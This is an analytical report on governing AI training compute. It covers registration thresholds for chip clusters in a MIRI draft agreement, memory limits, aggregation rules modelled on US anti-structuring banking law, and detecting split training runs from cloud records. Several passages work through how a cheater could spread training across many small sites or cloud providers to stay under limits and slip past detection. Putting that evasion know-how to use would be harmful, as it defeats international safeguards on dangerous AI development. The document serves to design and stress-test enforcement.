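One published objection to the draft is that its cluster limit is stricter than necessary. The objector argues that the largest training runs so far, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, have not caused a catastrophe, so it should be enough if an unregistered cluster would need about 50 years to complete one. At 50% of their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years, or 198 if algorithms became ten times as efficient. A cluster of 64 H100s would then need about 50 years, so the objector concludes that clusters of that size could stay unregistered.

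The MIRI team replied that the two sides were protecting different limits. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the size the objector had in mind. The team also suggested using 8-bit speeds, which would halve the objector's figures.

This reply is correct, but it shifts the disagreement to where the training threshold should be. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends 10²⁴ FLOP mainly on grounds of caution. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerously capable system, and current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. The team therefore wants the limit well below today's frontier, although it believes frontier models aren't yet dangerously capable. Someone who gives more weight to that belief could reasonably prefer a higher limit. If governments set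 the ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, the draft's two-year standard would allow unregistered clusters of 160 H100s instead of 16.

The objector's 50-year figure has two weaknesses that the reply doesn't mention. It assumes only a tenfold gain in algorithms over that period, which takes about two years at recent rates. It also applies to a single cluster. If dispersal caused no loss of efficiency, 25 clusters of 64 chips could do the same work in two years, using 1,600 H100s that would cost about $50 million at the 2025 price. Dispersal weakens the case for a 16-chip threshold in the same way, but a cheater would then have to run 100 sites.

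### Innocent owners

A lower threshold forces a cheater to use more sites, but it also obliges more people with no interest in forbidden training to register.

The American rules would have placed a light burden on very few companies. The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Each company would have emailed the department every quarter about its plans for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

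Registration under the MIRI draft involves much more than paperwork:

- The owner has to keep the chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit and where they can monitor what the chips are doing.
- The government gives an international body the location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and updates this register at least every 90 days.
- Anyone moving chips needs approval and has to give 14 days' notice.
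- A broken chip counts as a working one until the international body has certified its destruction.
- Owners of small clusters may have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues don't consider remote access too burdensome, because many organisations already use rented cloud computing this way. A hospital or defence contractor that bought its own chips to keep data on its premises would find it harder to accept.

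Scher and colleagues point out that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, but the limit would mostly affect organisations. Three standard eight-H100 servers in the same building would exceed it, and a university department or medium-sized company could easily own that many. There seems to be no public count of clusters this small, so nobody can say with confidence whether a limit of 16 would add thousands or tens of thousands of owners to the register, or how many more a limit of 8 would add. The only official estimate, from the Commerce Department, covers just the largest clusters.

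This gap matters for the verifier as well as for the owners. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. If a register of AI chips contained even a few thousand small clusters, inspectors would have several times as many places to visit, and most visits would find a lab or a company doing ordinary work. The draft lets the international body demand that chips be moved into fewer buildings, which would help, but the owners would bear the cost. A government could start estimating the cost of a threshold by counting the owners above it. Chip distributors' sales records would probably give a usable estimate before anyone signs a treaty.

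### Thresholds that inspectors can't enforce

A threshold has little deterrent value if inspectors can't find the clusters that exceed it. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They set their threshold at 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. The MIRI post on FLOP thresholds concedes that a cluster size of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

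A cheater who knows this could ignore the 16-chip limit and run a few illegal clusters of 60 to 100 chips. This would avoid much of the inefficiency of dispersal, and each cluster might be almost as hard to find as one with 16 chips. The cheater would then need fewer sites than a low threshold seems to require, because someone who breaks the training rule may break the registration rule too.

Still, a low threshold helps once inspectors have found a site. MIRI points out that the owner of a site below the threshold could deny doing anything forbidden. Inspectors would then have to prove that the site was training a model together with others. If the site is above the threshold and unregistered, possessing the chips is a violation regardless of how they are used. Lowering the threshold from 64 chips to 16 would therefore let inspectors prove a violation just by finding an unregistered site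 with 17 to 64 chips, even if it doesn't change their chance of finding one.

This suggests setting two thresholds, one above which owners must declare a cluster and a higher one above which inspectors monitor it. Owners of small clusters could file a short declaration, and only larger clusters would need a monitored facility. Undeclared possession would still be illegal, but the burden on innocent owners would be much smaller. Scher and colleagues consider tiers only as a timetable. Owners of more than 100,000 chips would declare them within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller owners later. They note that a longer timetable also gives a state more time to hide chips.

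### How a fixed number ages

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a model of a given ability about threefold each year. To give the same protection, the registration threshold would have to fall just as fast:

n(t) = 16 × 3^(−t)

where t is the number of years since the agreement began. The limit would be about 5 H100s after one year and 2 after two, and would drop below a single H100 after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

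Their solution is to ban the research that produces better algorithms, so a fixed limit of 16 H100s would last only as long as the ban works. If the ban were only partly effective and algorithms still improved by 50% a year, the rate Rahman assumes, the threshold would have to fall to about 5 H100s after three years and to one after seven.

The average rate may also understate how quickly compute needs can fall. MIRI says recent data appear to show much faster progress. Some progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to almost two years of average progress. A regulator could prepare for a steady decline but would have little warning of such a jump.

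A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as training efficiency improves, even before the agreement takes effect. The MIRI team imagines that the agreement would take one to two years to come into force. If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ FLOP would by then be worth as much as 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of drafting. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which the team describes as near-frontier models, took about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team's limit, set below the 2025 frontier, could therefore allow models about as good as these by the time it applied.

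A threshold that counted chips would become looser with every generation, because 16 new chips can do more than 16 old ones. The MIRI draft bases its threshold on computing capacity, so a cluster of faster chips reaches it with fewer chips. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run, for example, would have had to register because each had at least eight B200s.

But if computation per dollar continues to grow 1.37-fold a year, 16 H100-equivalents, which cost $500,000 in 2025, will cost about $270,000 after two years and $100,000 after five. More universities and small companies will then cross the threshold without changing how they work, and a cheater's costs will fall at the same rate.

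Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare innocent owners. No fixed number can satisfy both, so the procedure for changing the number may matter as much as its initial value. Under the draft, the head of the international technical body can change it immediately if inaction would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. If either country were secretly training on small sites, it could veto any lasting reduction in the threshold and plausibly cite the burden on its own universities and companies.

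### A limit on memory

Chips with the same speed can have very different amounts of memory. This matters a lot for dispersed training, because memory limits the size of the model at each site. Scher and colleagues recognised that memory varies but judged that it matters less than operations per second.

From C = 6 × N × D, the number of training tokens per parameter is

D / N = C / (6 × N²)

Halving a model's size quadruples the number of training tokens per parameter for the same compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with 250 billion parameters gets about 27 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best balance between model size and training data. A model with 91 billion parameters gets about 200.

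NVIDIA's A100 is slower than the H100, but each chip in its larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. An owner can keep 50 of them under the original limit, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, or three times as much as 16 H100s have. Rahman therefore proposed a second limit, and MIRI published the amended definition in April 2026. An owner must now also register any cluster whose accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. ("Accelerator" is another word for an AI chip.)

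The effect depends heavily on chip type. The table is calculated from the speeds and memory sizes Rahman lists. The last column gives the capacity still available to an unregistered site.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their memory (gigabytes) | Most chips under both limits | Capacity left (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 1,280 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 7 | 1,344 | 6 | 13.6 |
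| NVIDIA GH200 | 16 | 2,304 | 8 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 | 13 | 6.0 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 50 | 4,000 | 16 | 5.0 |

The amendment cuts the capacity of a site with A100s by two-thirds but doesn't reduce that of a site with H100s. The GB200, the newest chip in the table, is fast enough relative to its memory that the second limit hardly matters. The amendment mainly affects certain chips already in circulation, including Chinese ones, which is useful because a cheater is likely to have older hardware that isn't tracked in any register.

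The burden of registration falls on the same chips. Rahman considers it minimal because workstations and eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes remain well below the limit. That is true of H100 servers, but eight GB200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, which exceeds the limit. At Rahman's price of $7,000 per A100, the smallest A100 cluster that must be registered now has about $120,000 worth of chips, down from about $360,000. A university that bought 20 A100s several years ago would have to register them, although together they are only about as fast as six H100s.

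The wording also needs work. Rahman assumes that the limit won't affect studios that render films on graphics cards, because these cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. But the amended definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include both. Excluding graphics cards also has a drawback, since Pluralis-8B showed that they can contribute to training a language model. In one passage, Rahman gives the registration limit as 4,000 gigabytes instead of 1,280. This is presumably a mistake, because a limit of 4,000 would not cover the 50-chip A100 site.

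### Does the memory limit work?

Rahman reports that the amendment cuts the largest model that one unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater would need roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. The earlier post from MIRI also gives a fivefold increase in sites, but says that the cost of a "frontier-scale" model nearly doubles. The two cost figures may refer to runs of different sizes, and the simulator may have changed between publications.

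The fivefold increase in sites and the 50% increase in cost can't both describe the same run with H100s. Without the memory limit, the cheapest network for 10²⁵ FLOP has 34 sites and costs $31 million. Five times as many sites, with 16 H100s each, would cost about $137 million, an increase of roughly 350%. A 50% increase, to $46 million, pays for only 57 such sites. The 50% probably pays for the same amount of training but produces a worse model. Training a model of 91 billion parameters to 10²⁵ FLOP on 57 sites would use about 36 times the optimal amount of text. Judging by the penalties in Rahman's results for similar cases, the model's quality-adjusted compute would be around 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 6.4 × 10²⁴ without the limit. Matching the original quality would take many more sites, so a fivefold increase is plausible.

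The amendment hurts a cheater training at around 10²⁵ FLOP, more by lowering the model's quality than by raising the cost of hardware. It also affects the GH200 or A100 networks that match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B.

For the other targets, the cheapest networks already comply with the new limit. In Rahman's simulator, the cheapest networks for 10²⁴ FLOP, GPT-5's compute and 10²⁶ FLOP use sites with 16 H100s. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the definition covers only clusters with more, so the number of sites and their cost stay the same. The limit also changes nothing at 10²⁵ FLOP if the sites have links of 300 megabits or 1 gigabit a second, which a cheater could probably afford, because the cheapest networks with those links also use 16 H100s per site.

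According to Rahman's paper, the limit makes evasion expensive and complex but not impossible, so MIRI's claim that the change "closes the distributed training loophole" is too strong. Even the paper's weaker claim holds only for the middle of the range. At 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban in MIRI's draft begins, two sites with 16 H100s each are still enough and still cost $1.6 million.

Lowering the thresholds further wouldn't solve this problem. The whole run needs only about 20 H100s for two years, or a few more to make up for dispersal. If governments required registration above 4 H100s and 320 gigabytes of memory, a cheater would need only five or six sites. Each site could hold a model of at most 23 billion parameters, so the resulting model would be worse, but it would still exceed the legal limit. The lower threshold would also require the owner of a single eight-chip server to register it.

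## Rules that add split compute back together

Some bank customers split a large sum into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. In American law, one rule adds the parts together, and a separate law makes the splitting itself a crime. Governments could write both kinds of rules for AI chips, though chips are harder to count than cash deposits.

### How American banks count cash

A bank in the United States must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. Without a further rule, a customer could avoid the report by depositing $6,000 at each of two branches. The *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) therefore treats a bank and all its domestic branches as one institution. It also requires the bank to treat several transactions as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000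 in one business day.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in cash into his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's account. The bank has to add the deposits together and report $11,000 only if it knows that the same man made both.

Someone who deposits $9,000 every day never reaches the daily reporting threshold. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report, whether at one bank or several, even if the money is legal. It also applies to attempts and to people who help. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender breaks another law at the same time or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

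There is better evidence on how well the reporting duty works than on the ban on splitting. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. They write that regulators didn't enforce bank reporting from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986, according to the history printed with the statute. (Egan and Heim date this to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but that act only widened the existing law.)

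People apparently began to split transactions in earnest once the threshold had consequences. A regulator who starts to enforce a threshold for chips should expect the same and have a rule against splitting ready. We can't tell from this history how much splitting goes undetected, and conviction counts wouldn't settle it either, since a low count could mean that the law deters people or that investigators miss them.

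The system depends on banks, which see every deposit and have to report their own customers. Cloud companies are in a similar position. They bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how many operations a customer has bought without looking at the customer's code or data, as Egan and Heim point out. But a developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company, so the government has to learn who holds which chips from sales records or from the owners themselves.

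### What a rule can add up

A rule for chips has to specify which ones belong together. There are five obvious ways to do this.

| Add up chips by | Splitting it catches | Splitting it misses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | several companies sharing one building | any split between buildings | a visit to the premises |
| Network link | buildings joined by fast fibre | training over ordinary connections | the capacity of the links |
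| Ownership or control | one owner's chips at any number of sites | hidden owners, and separate owners who cooperate | company records, contracts, payments |
| Joint workload | any sites that train one model, whoever owns them | nothing in principle | proof of what the chips compute |
| Time | work done in stages, or on different chips in turn | runs longer than the counting period | usage records for the whole period |

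Location and network links are the easiest to check because they are physical facts about a site, but low-communication training needs neither closeness nor fast links. The MIRI draft counts chips together if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second. In Rahman's simulations, the cheapest network for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP had 34 sites with 100-megabit-a-second links, which add up to 3.4 gigabits. Even the version with 1-gigabit-a-second links had only 16 sites, for a total of 16 gigabits. A network of several hundred sites would exceed 25 gigabits, but inspectors can't add up its links until they know which sites belong to it.

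Counting by ownership doesn't depend on how the sites communicate or on what their chips are doing. But it also covers innocent owners. A university where ten departments each have one eight-chip server would count as one owner with 80 chips, even if the departments have never shared a computation. Rented chips, which one company owns and another controls, would probably have to count towards both companies' totals.

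A limit on compute per month or per year in effect limits how many chips can run continuously. To catch a two-year run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a monthly limit would have to be a twenty-fourth of that, about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which 20 H100s can do in a month at 40% of their 8-bit speed. Many ordinary cloud customers use that many. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a month would spare them, but it would allow 480 H100s to run continuously.

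Banking law partly solves this problem by linking payments according to what they are for. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires businesses that receive cash to report payments, including instalments and "related transactions". An equivalent rule would count all the compute that goes into one model, however long the training takes.

The EU AI Act already adds split compute back together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology) quotes the relevant text, which adds up compute across the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The quoted text doesn't mention location or ownership, so a run at 34 sites counts the same as one in a single building. It also seems broad enough to include generating the model's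 answers during reinforcement learning, which took about four-fifths of the compute in INTELLECT-2. Published estimates of training compute, by contrast, usually cover only the final pretraining run.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have counted a large model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. With less fine-tuning, it would have remained a derivative of the original. Developers could stay under a threshold like this by splitting fine-tuning into successive rounds, unless regulators add the rounds together.

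The American export rule known as the diffusion rule, which the government issued in January 2025 and has since withdrawn, set yearly limits on the chips each buyer could obtain. Such a limit counts all the chips a buyer obtains in a year, wherever the buyer puts them. But it needs a clear rule on affiliated companies, or someone who owns six companies could claim six allowances.

### Thirty-four sites and one owner

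Suppose one person owns six companies, which together hold 34 sites with 16 H100s each, or 544 chips in total. The sites have links of 100 megabits a second. Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP has the same number of sites, but this example uses H100s so that each site also stays within MIRI's memory limit.

Counting chips by location would find nothing, because no site has more than the 16 chips that an owner may leave unregistered under the MIRI draft. The links between sites are also far slower than 25 gigabits a second. Counting by company would require all six companies to register, since four have 96 chips each and two have 80. But if a separate company owned each site, this count would find nothing either. Only a rule that traces the companies to the person behind them reliably counts all 544 chips.

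Banks face the same problem. One FinCEN ruling concerned a man who was the main owner of three businesses with separate accounts. When one account ran short, money came from the others, and the staff of all three businesses were paid from one account. Similar evidence, such as shared technicians, shared budgets or the same person approving purchases, would help a verifier show that the six chip companies are really one enterprise.

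Formal ownership is weaker evidence. Egan and Heim report that shell companies have made enforcement difficult for FinCEN, which responded by requiring companies to name their beneficial owners. The rule defined a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. The control test matters most for chips, because the person who decides what a site computes may not own any of it.

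The count would also have to be quick. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, the 34 sites perform about 3.7 × 10²² operations a day. They would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 27 days and the EU's 10²⁵ in nine months. The draft requires governments to update their chip registers every 90 days, and in that time the sites could perform three times the draft's limit. Owners would therefore have to declare chips when they buy them.

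An advantage of the ownership rule is that it obliges the owner of the 34 sites to register and accept monitoring without accusing them of anything. Common ownership doesn't prove that anyone is training a forbidden model, since the sites could be clinics that each run a medical chatbot. If the sites belong to 34 separate people who cooperate, as the contributors to INTELLECT-1 did, the ownership rule fails and only a rule about joint workloads covers them.

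### The draft's joint-workload clause

Besides its tests of location and link speed, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". This clause sets no minimum link speed or maximum distance, and it applies regardless of who owns the chips. The 34 sites would therefore be an illegal cluster from the day they began to train together. If the sites worked separately, their owner wouldn't have to declare them, because common ownership isn't one of the draft's tests.

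The draft also forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape registration. This clearly covers breaking up an existing cluster, but less clearly covers buying chips for small sites from the start, since there is then no cluster to break up. Another provision forbids networking unregistered chips into a cluster, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training. This fills most of the gap, but again requires proof of what the chips were doing.

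The word "workloads" is probably too broad. A company might run a customer-service chatbot from five offices with eight chips each and send each question to whichever office is free. Its chips arguably perform a workload together without training a model. The clause could instead refer to chips that contribute to training the same model. "Contribute" would have to include generating answers for reinforcement learning, because operators of sites that do only this could otherwise claim to be running a model rather than training it.

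The main problem is that a joint workload can't be detected from any one site, and better wording wouldn't solve it. An inspector who finds one of the 34 sites finds sixteen chips that anyone is allowed to own. The owner can say the chips run a chatbot or train small models within the law.

The second excuse is weaker than it looks, because the draft requires governments to report any training run above 10²² FLOP, and sixteen H100s reach that in about nine days. If a site's records show that it has trained one model for a month, that is a violation even if no other site exists. The owner would have to claim that the site did several short runs instead, and the saved versions of the model could disprove that.

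Inspectors might also detect the network from the model itself, because in DiLoCo every site has a full copy. Training a model of 91 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, or two and a half years on sixteen H100s. If inspectors found a well-trained model of that size at a sixteen-H100 site that had been open for six months, the site couldn't have trained it alone. The owner might say it came from elsewhere, but inspectors could compare it with published models. This evidence is promising, but inspectors can collect it only if the law gives them access to stored models as well as the building.

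### Who has to prove what

The MIRI draft's one presumption is that AI development that is unauthorised and breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser therefore doesn't have to prove motive, but must first show that a run exceeded a limit, which is the hard part when the run is dispersed.

A more helpful rule would treat undeclared sites under common control as one cluster unless the owner shows that they work separately. In the example, a verifier would then have to prove who controls the 34 sites, but not what their chips computed. Contracts and payments may provide evidence of that control. The owner has the usage logs and can produce them more easily than an inspector can reconstruct them.

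Such a rule could be unfair to owners who can't open their records, such as a hospital with confidential patient data. Egan and Heim note that some cloud companies also sell services designed so that the company can't see what a customer is computing. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only to owners who failed to declare their sites. A hospital group that filed a list of its chips then wouldn't have to prove anything about its workloads unless other evidence raised suspicion.

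This makes the duty to declare affiliates important. Each owner would list every site it controls, including those below the threshold, along with its parent companies, its subsidiaries and the people who ultimately control these companies. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies collect similar information about large customers, check it against government registers and investigate anyone the customer sublets compute to. Leaving a site off the list would itself be an offence, which a prosecutor could prove with a purchase record and a lease, without having to understand the model.

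Cloud companies also need a reason to look for linked accounts. The ordinary bank rule applies only if the bank knows that transactions are linked, which gives banks a reason not to find out. The Code of Federal Regulations is stricter with casinos, which count as knowing about a link if any employee learns of it at work, including from the casino's own books. Under a similar rule, a cloud company couldn't claim ignorance if its billing records showed one customer behind several accounts.

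Customers who divide their work among several cloud companies are harder to catch, because each company sees only its own part. Egan and Heim want the companies to share information, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. They ask the government for guidance on what the law allows. Two years later, Kryś and colleagues, including Egan, found that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

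Finally, splitting could itself be a crime, as it is in banking. Prosecutors would have to show only that the owner divided the chips to avoid registration, not that the owner ever exceeded a training limit. The law could also cover people who help, such as an adviser who sets up the companies.

The need to prove purpose protects businesses with good reasons to have many small sites, but it also makes convictions harder to get. A series of $9,900 deposits looks suspicious because few people naturally deal in that amount. Sixteen H100s are two standard servers, so many owners will have exactly that number for innocent reasons. Prosecutors would need messages, advice or testimony showing why the owner chose small sites.

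The MIRI draft's ban on splitting compute binds governments, and the penalties it asks them to impose on individuals concern forbidden research. The draft therefore doesn't make splitting a crime. Each government would have to write its own law against it, and an owner could look for the country with the weakest law.

### Do thresholds tell evaders how to split?

Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, made a more basic objection in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). Governments were considering rules that would require data centres to check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a large model. Ball argued that such a threshold gives anyone who wants to avoid the check "precise instructions for how to do so". They can split the run across enough data centres, perhaps only three or four, to stay below the limit at each.

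Ball wasn't sure this would ever work. He wrote that nobody knew whether a developer could split a run between data centres with different owners, how many sites it could use, how close they had to be or whether they could use different kinds of chips. Later work has answered many of these questions in favour of his argument. INTELLECT-1 ran in data centres on three continents with hardware from 30 contributors, and Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model on two generations of chips at once.

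But the objection applies mainly to thresholds that count each facility separately. The California bill that Ball discusses refers to the compute that "a customer" uses. Under that wording, a customer would gain nothing by spreading a run over four data centres of the same cloud company, but might by using four companies. People will always know what to stay below if a threshold is published, but an aggregation rule would make them split the compute among seemingly independent owners, not just among sites. Finding 34 people who will pretend to be those owners is harder than renting space in 34 buildings.

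Transformer presented the opposite view in 2025, based on interviews with the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They considered the fears overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across many locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and a government programme for sharing this information could expose a customer who split a run among several providers. Anyone else who tried to join many small sites would need large amounts of new fibre, which is easy to notice.

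This argument is convincing for the largest models. A run the size of Grok 4 takes about 20,000 H100s for a year at 40% of their 8-bit speed, or 40,000 at 40% of their 16-bit speed, and few organisations could obtain that many without attracting attention. The argument is much less convincing for the limits in the MIRI draft. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 20 H100s for two years, and one of 10²⁵ needs about 200, before any losses from dispersal. Far more than a dozen organisations own that many. The point about fibre doesn't hold at this scale either, because all of Covenant-72B's updates went through ordinary internet connections and cloud storage.

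Transformer cautions that a shift to reinforcement learning may remove the need for the large facilities and fibre projects that make developers easy to monitor.

### When the state is the cheater

All these rules depend on enforcement by someone independent of the cheater. A company faces tax offices, courts, banks and suppliers that it doesn't control, whose records could contradict a false declaration. A government that runs a secret training programme controls the company register and the prosecutors, and it can put its sites under ministries or military units that never appear in commercial records.

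Counting chips by owner is also of little use when the suspect is a government. A government in a sense controls every chip on its territory, so the rule would count all the country's chips together. Foreign verifiers would gain little from a list of affiliates that the suspected government compiled itself.

The MIRI draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can find a violation, then demand more monitoring, require the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto a council finding against themselves, even under a presumption that shifted the burden of proof to them.

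The draft lets a country act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the council, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or force. In practice, the evidence would have to convince a rival government to take that risk, and finding one site with sixteen chips and a plausible explanation probably wouldn't be enough.

Egan and Heim describe the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. It puts pressure on governments by listing countries with poor controls and asking its members to take extra precautions with customers from them. In August 2023, its high-risk list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. This pressure works best on isolated countries, and the countries most able to train a forbidden model are much harder to isolate.

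## Network traffic and cloud records as signs of joint training

Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, and this exchange is the most direct evidence of joint training. A verifier could look for it in internet traffic. If the sites are rented, cloud companies could also compare their records of who used how many chips and where the data went. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether this would work, mainly because some assume the chips are rented and others assume the cheater owns them.

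### Adding up cloud jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) makes the optimistic case for detection. It proposes that cloud companies examine each job a customer runs on rented chips, then add up the jobs that could be parts of one training run.

The cloud company starts by classifying each job:

1. If the customer declares that the job is training, the company records it as training.
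2. Otherwise, the company works out the total operations the rented chips could perform, their operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines.
3. If all three numbers exceed set thresholds, the job counts as training. If only one or two do, it counts as potentially training. If none does, the company clears it.

The next stage looks at all of one customer's jobs that the classification didn't clear, at any cloud company:

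1. It adds up jobs that follow one another, because a customer could pass a half-trained model from one job to the next.
2. It adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, called D.
3. It adds up combinations of both kinds.
4. If any total exceeds the legal limit on operations, or if the combined speed would allow a frontier-sized run within three to four years, the customer is due for inspection.

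For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ in the classification stage, because each part of a split run is smaller than the whole. A job below all the thresholds is dropped before any jobs are added together, so the gap between the threshold and the legal limit must be wide enough to catch the smallest parts a cheater might use.

Seferis and Fist argue that customers won't defeat the classification by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the work that training needs. This is convincing for the number of operations but less so for data exchange, which low-communication training methods are designed to reduce.

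### A run split over four clouds

Suppose the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations and a customer rents 900 H100s from each of four cloud companies for a year. The method counts the operations the chips could perform at full speed. This overstates the real work, so the method errs towards flagging too much.

- Each job could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the classification threshold of 10²⁴ but below the legal limit.
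- Each job runs at 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Reaching 10²⁶ in three years takes 1.06 × 10¹⁸, so each job stays just under the speed threshold.
- The machines within each job use fast data-centre links, which exceed the link threshold.

Each job exceeds two of the three thresholds, so it counts as potential training. Together, the four jobs could run at more than three times the threshold speed and perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit. The method flags the customer if the jobs exchange more than D.

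Seferis and Fist would set the threshold D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in training and reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. A model suited to 10²⁶ operations has about a trillion parameters, so one gradient at 16 bits per parameter is 2 terabytes. Over 100,000 training steps, each job would send 200,000 terabytes under plain data parallelism. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a D of 200 terabytes. DiLoCo with 100 inner steps would send 2,000 terabytes per job, ten times the threshold, so the method would catch it.

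It would miss a run with Covenant-72B's settings. With 30 inner steps and messages 146 times smaller than full 32-bit updates, each job would send only about 90 terabytes. A cloud company could lower D to 20 terabytes, but it would then flag more customers who are only copying datasets or backups between clouds.

Seferis and Fist say their method fails in one case, when training needs almost no communication, as when a developer trains the experts in a mixture-of-experts model separately and combines them at the end. They think traffic would still be easy to detect after a 1,000-fold reduction, and add that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. A job that looks like training also has little reason to send data outside its own cluster, so steady outside traffic would be suspicious in itself.

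In the example, Covenant-72B's settings cut the data each job sends by a factor of about 2,200 compared with plain data parallelism, more than twice the reduction that Seferis and Fist mention. A cloud company that measures outgoing traffic would still notice the remaining 90 terabytes. Large runs therefore haven't reached the failure case yet, but the threshold has to be much lower than the original reasoning suggests.

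### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through the ways a customer might split a run. They haven't tried it on any cloud company's records, so nobody knows how many runs it would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag. They also make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record the chips, duration, link speed and data traffic of every job without looking at the customer's code or data. They already collect most of this.
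- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator. This happens only in part today, and Seferis and Fist see it as mainly a political problem, because American, European and Chinese authorities would have to cooperate.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist consider a method good enough if it forces a cheater to take three years or more, because other developers will have moved ahead by then.

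The first assumption is reasonable for the largest models, but far more than ten companies could host one part of a run at the MIRI draft's limit, because each part needs only two eight-chip servers.

The speed threshold also becomes unworkable at low limits. It equals about 1,070 H100s at full speed for a limit of 10²⁶, 107 for the EU's 10²⁵, and about 11 for the MIRI draft's limit. Anyone who rents more chips than the threshold, even for a week to run a chatbot, would be due for inspection. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be large enough to cause them, but with a threshold of 11 chips, inspectors would have to visit a large share of the customers who rent AI chips.

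As written, the method also adds up jobs for only one customer at a time. If four partners, or four front companies, each rented one of the clusters in the example, the cloud companies would first have to find out that the customers were linked. Adding up all jobs that exchange a lot of data, whoever runs them, might work better, since the traffic already shows the connection.

### Telling training from other work

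The classification needs only a rough guess about what each job is doing, but a better guess would save many inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. It also notes that accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud companies and that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise. Several studies published later in 2026 did test this.

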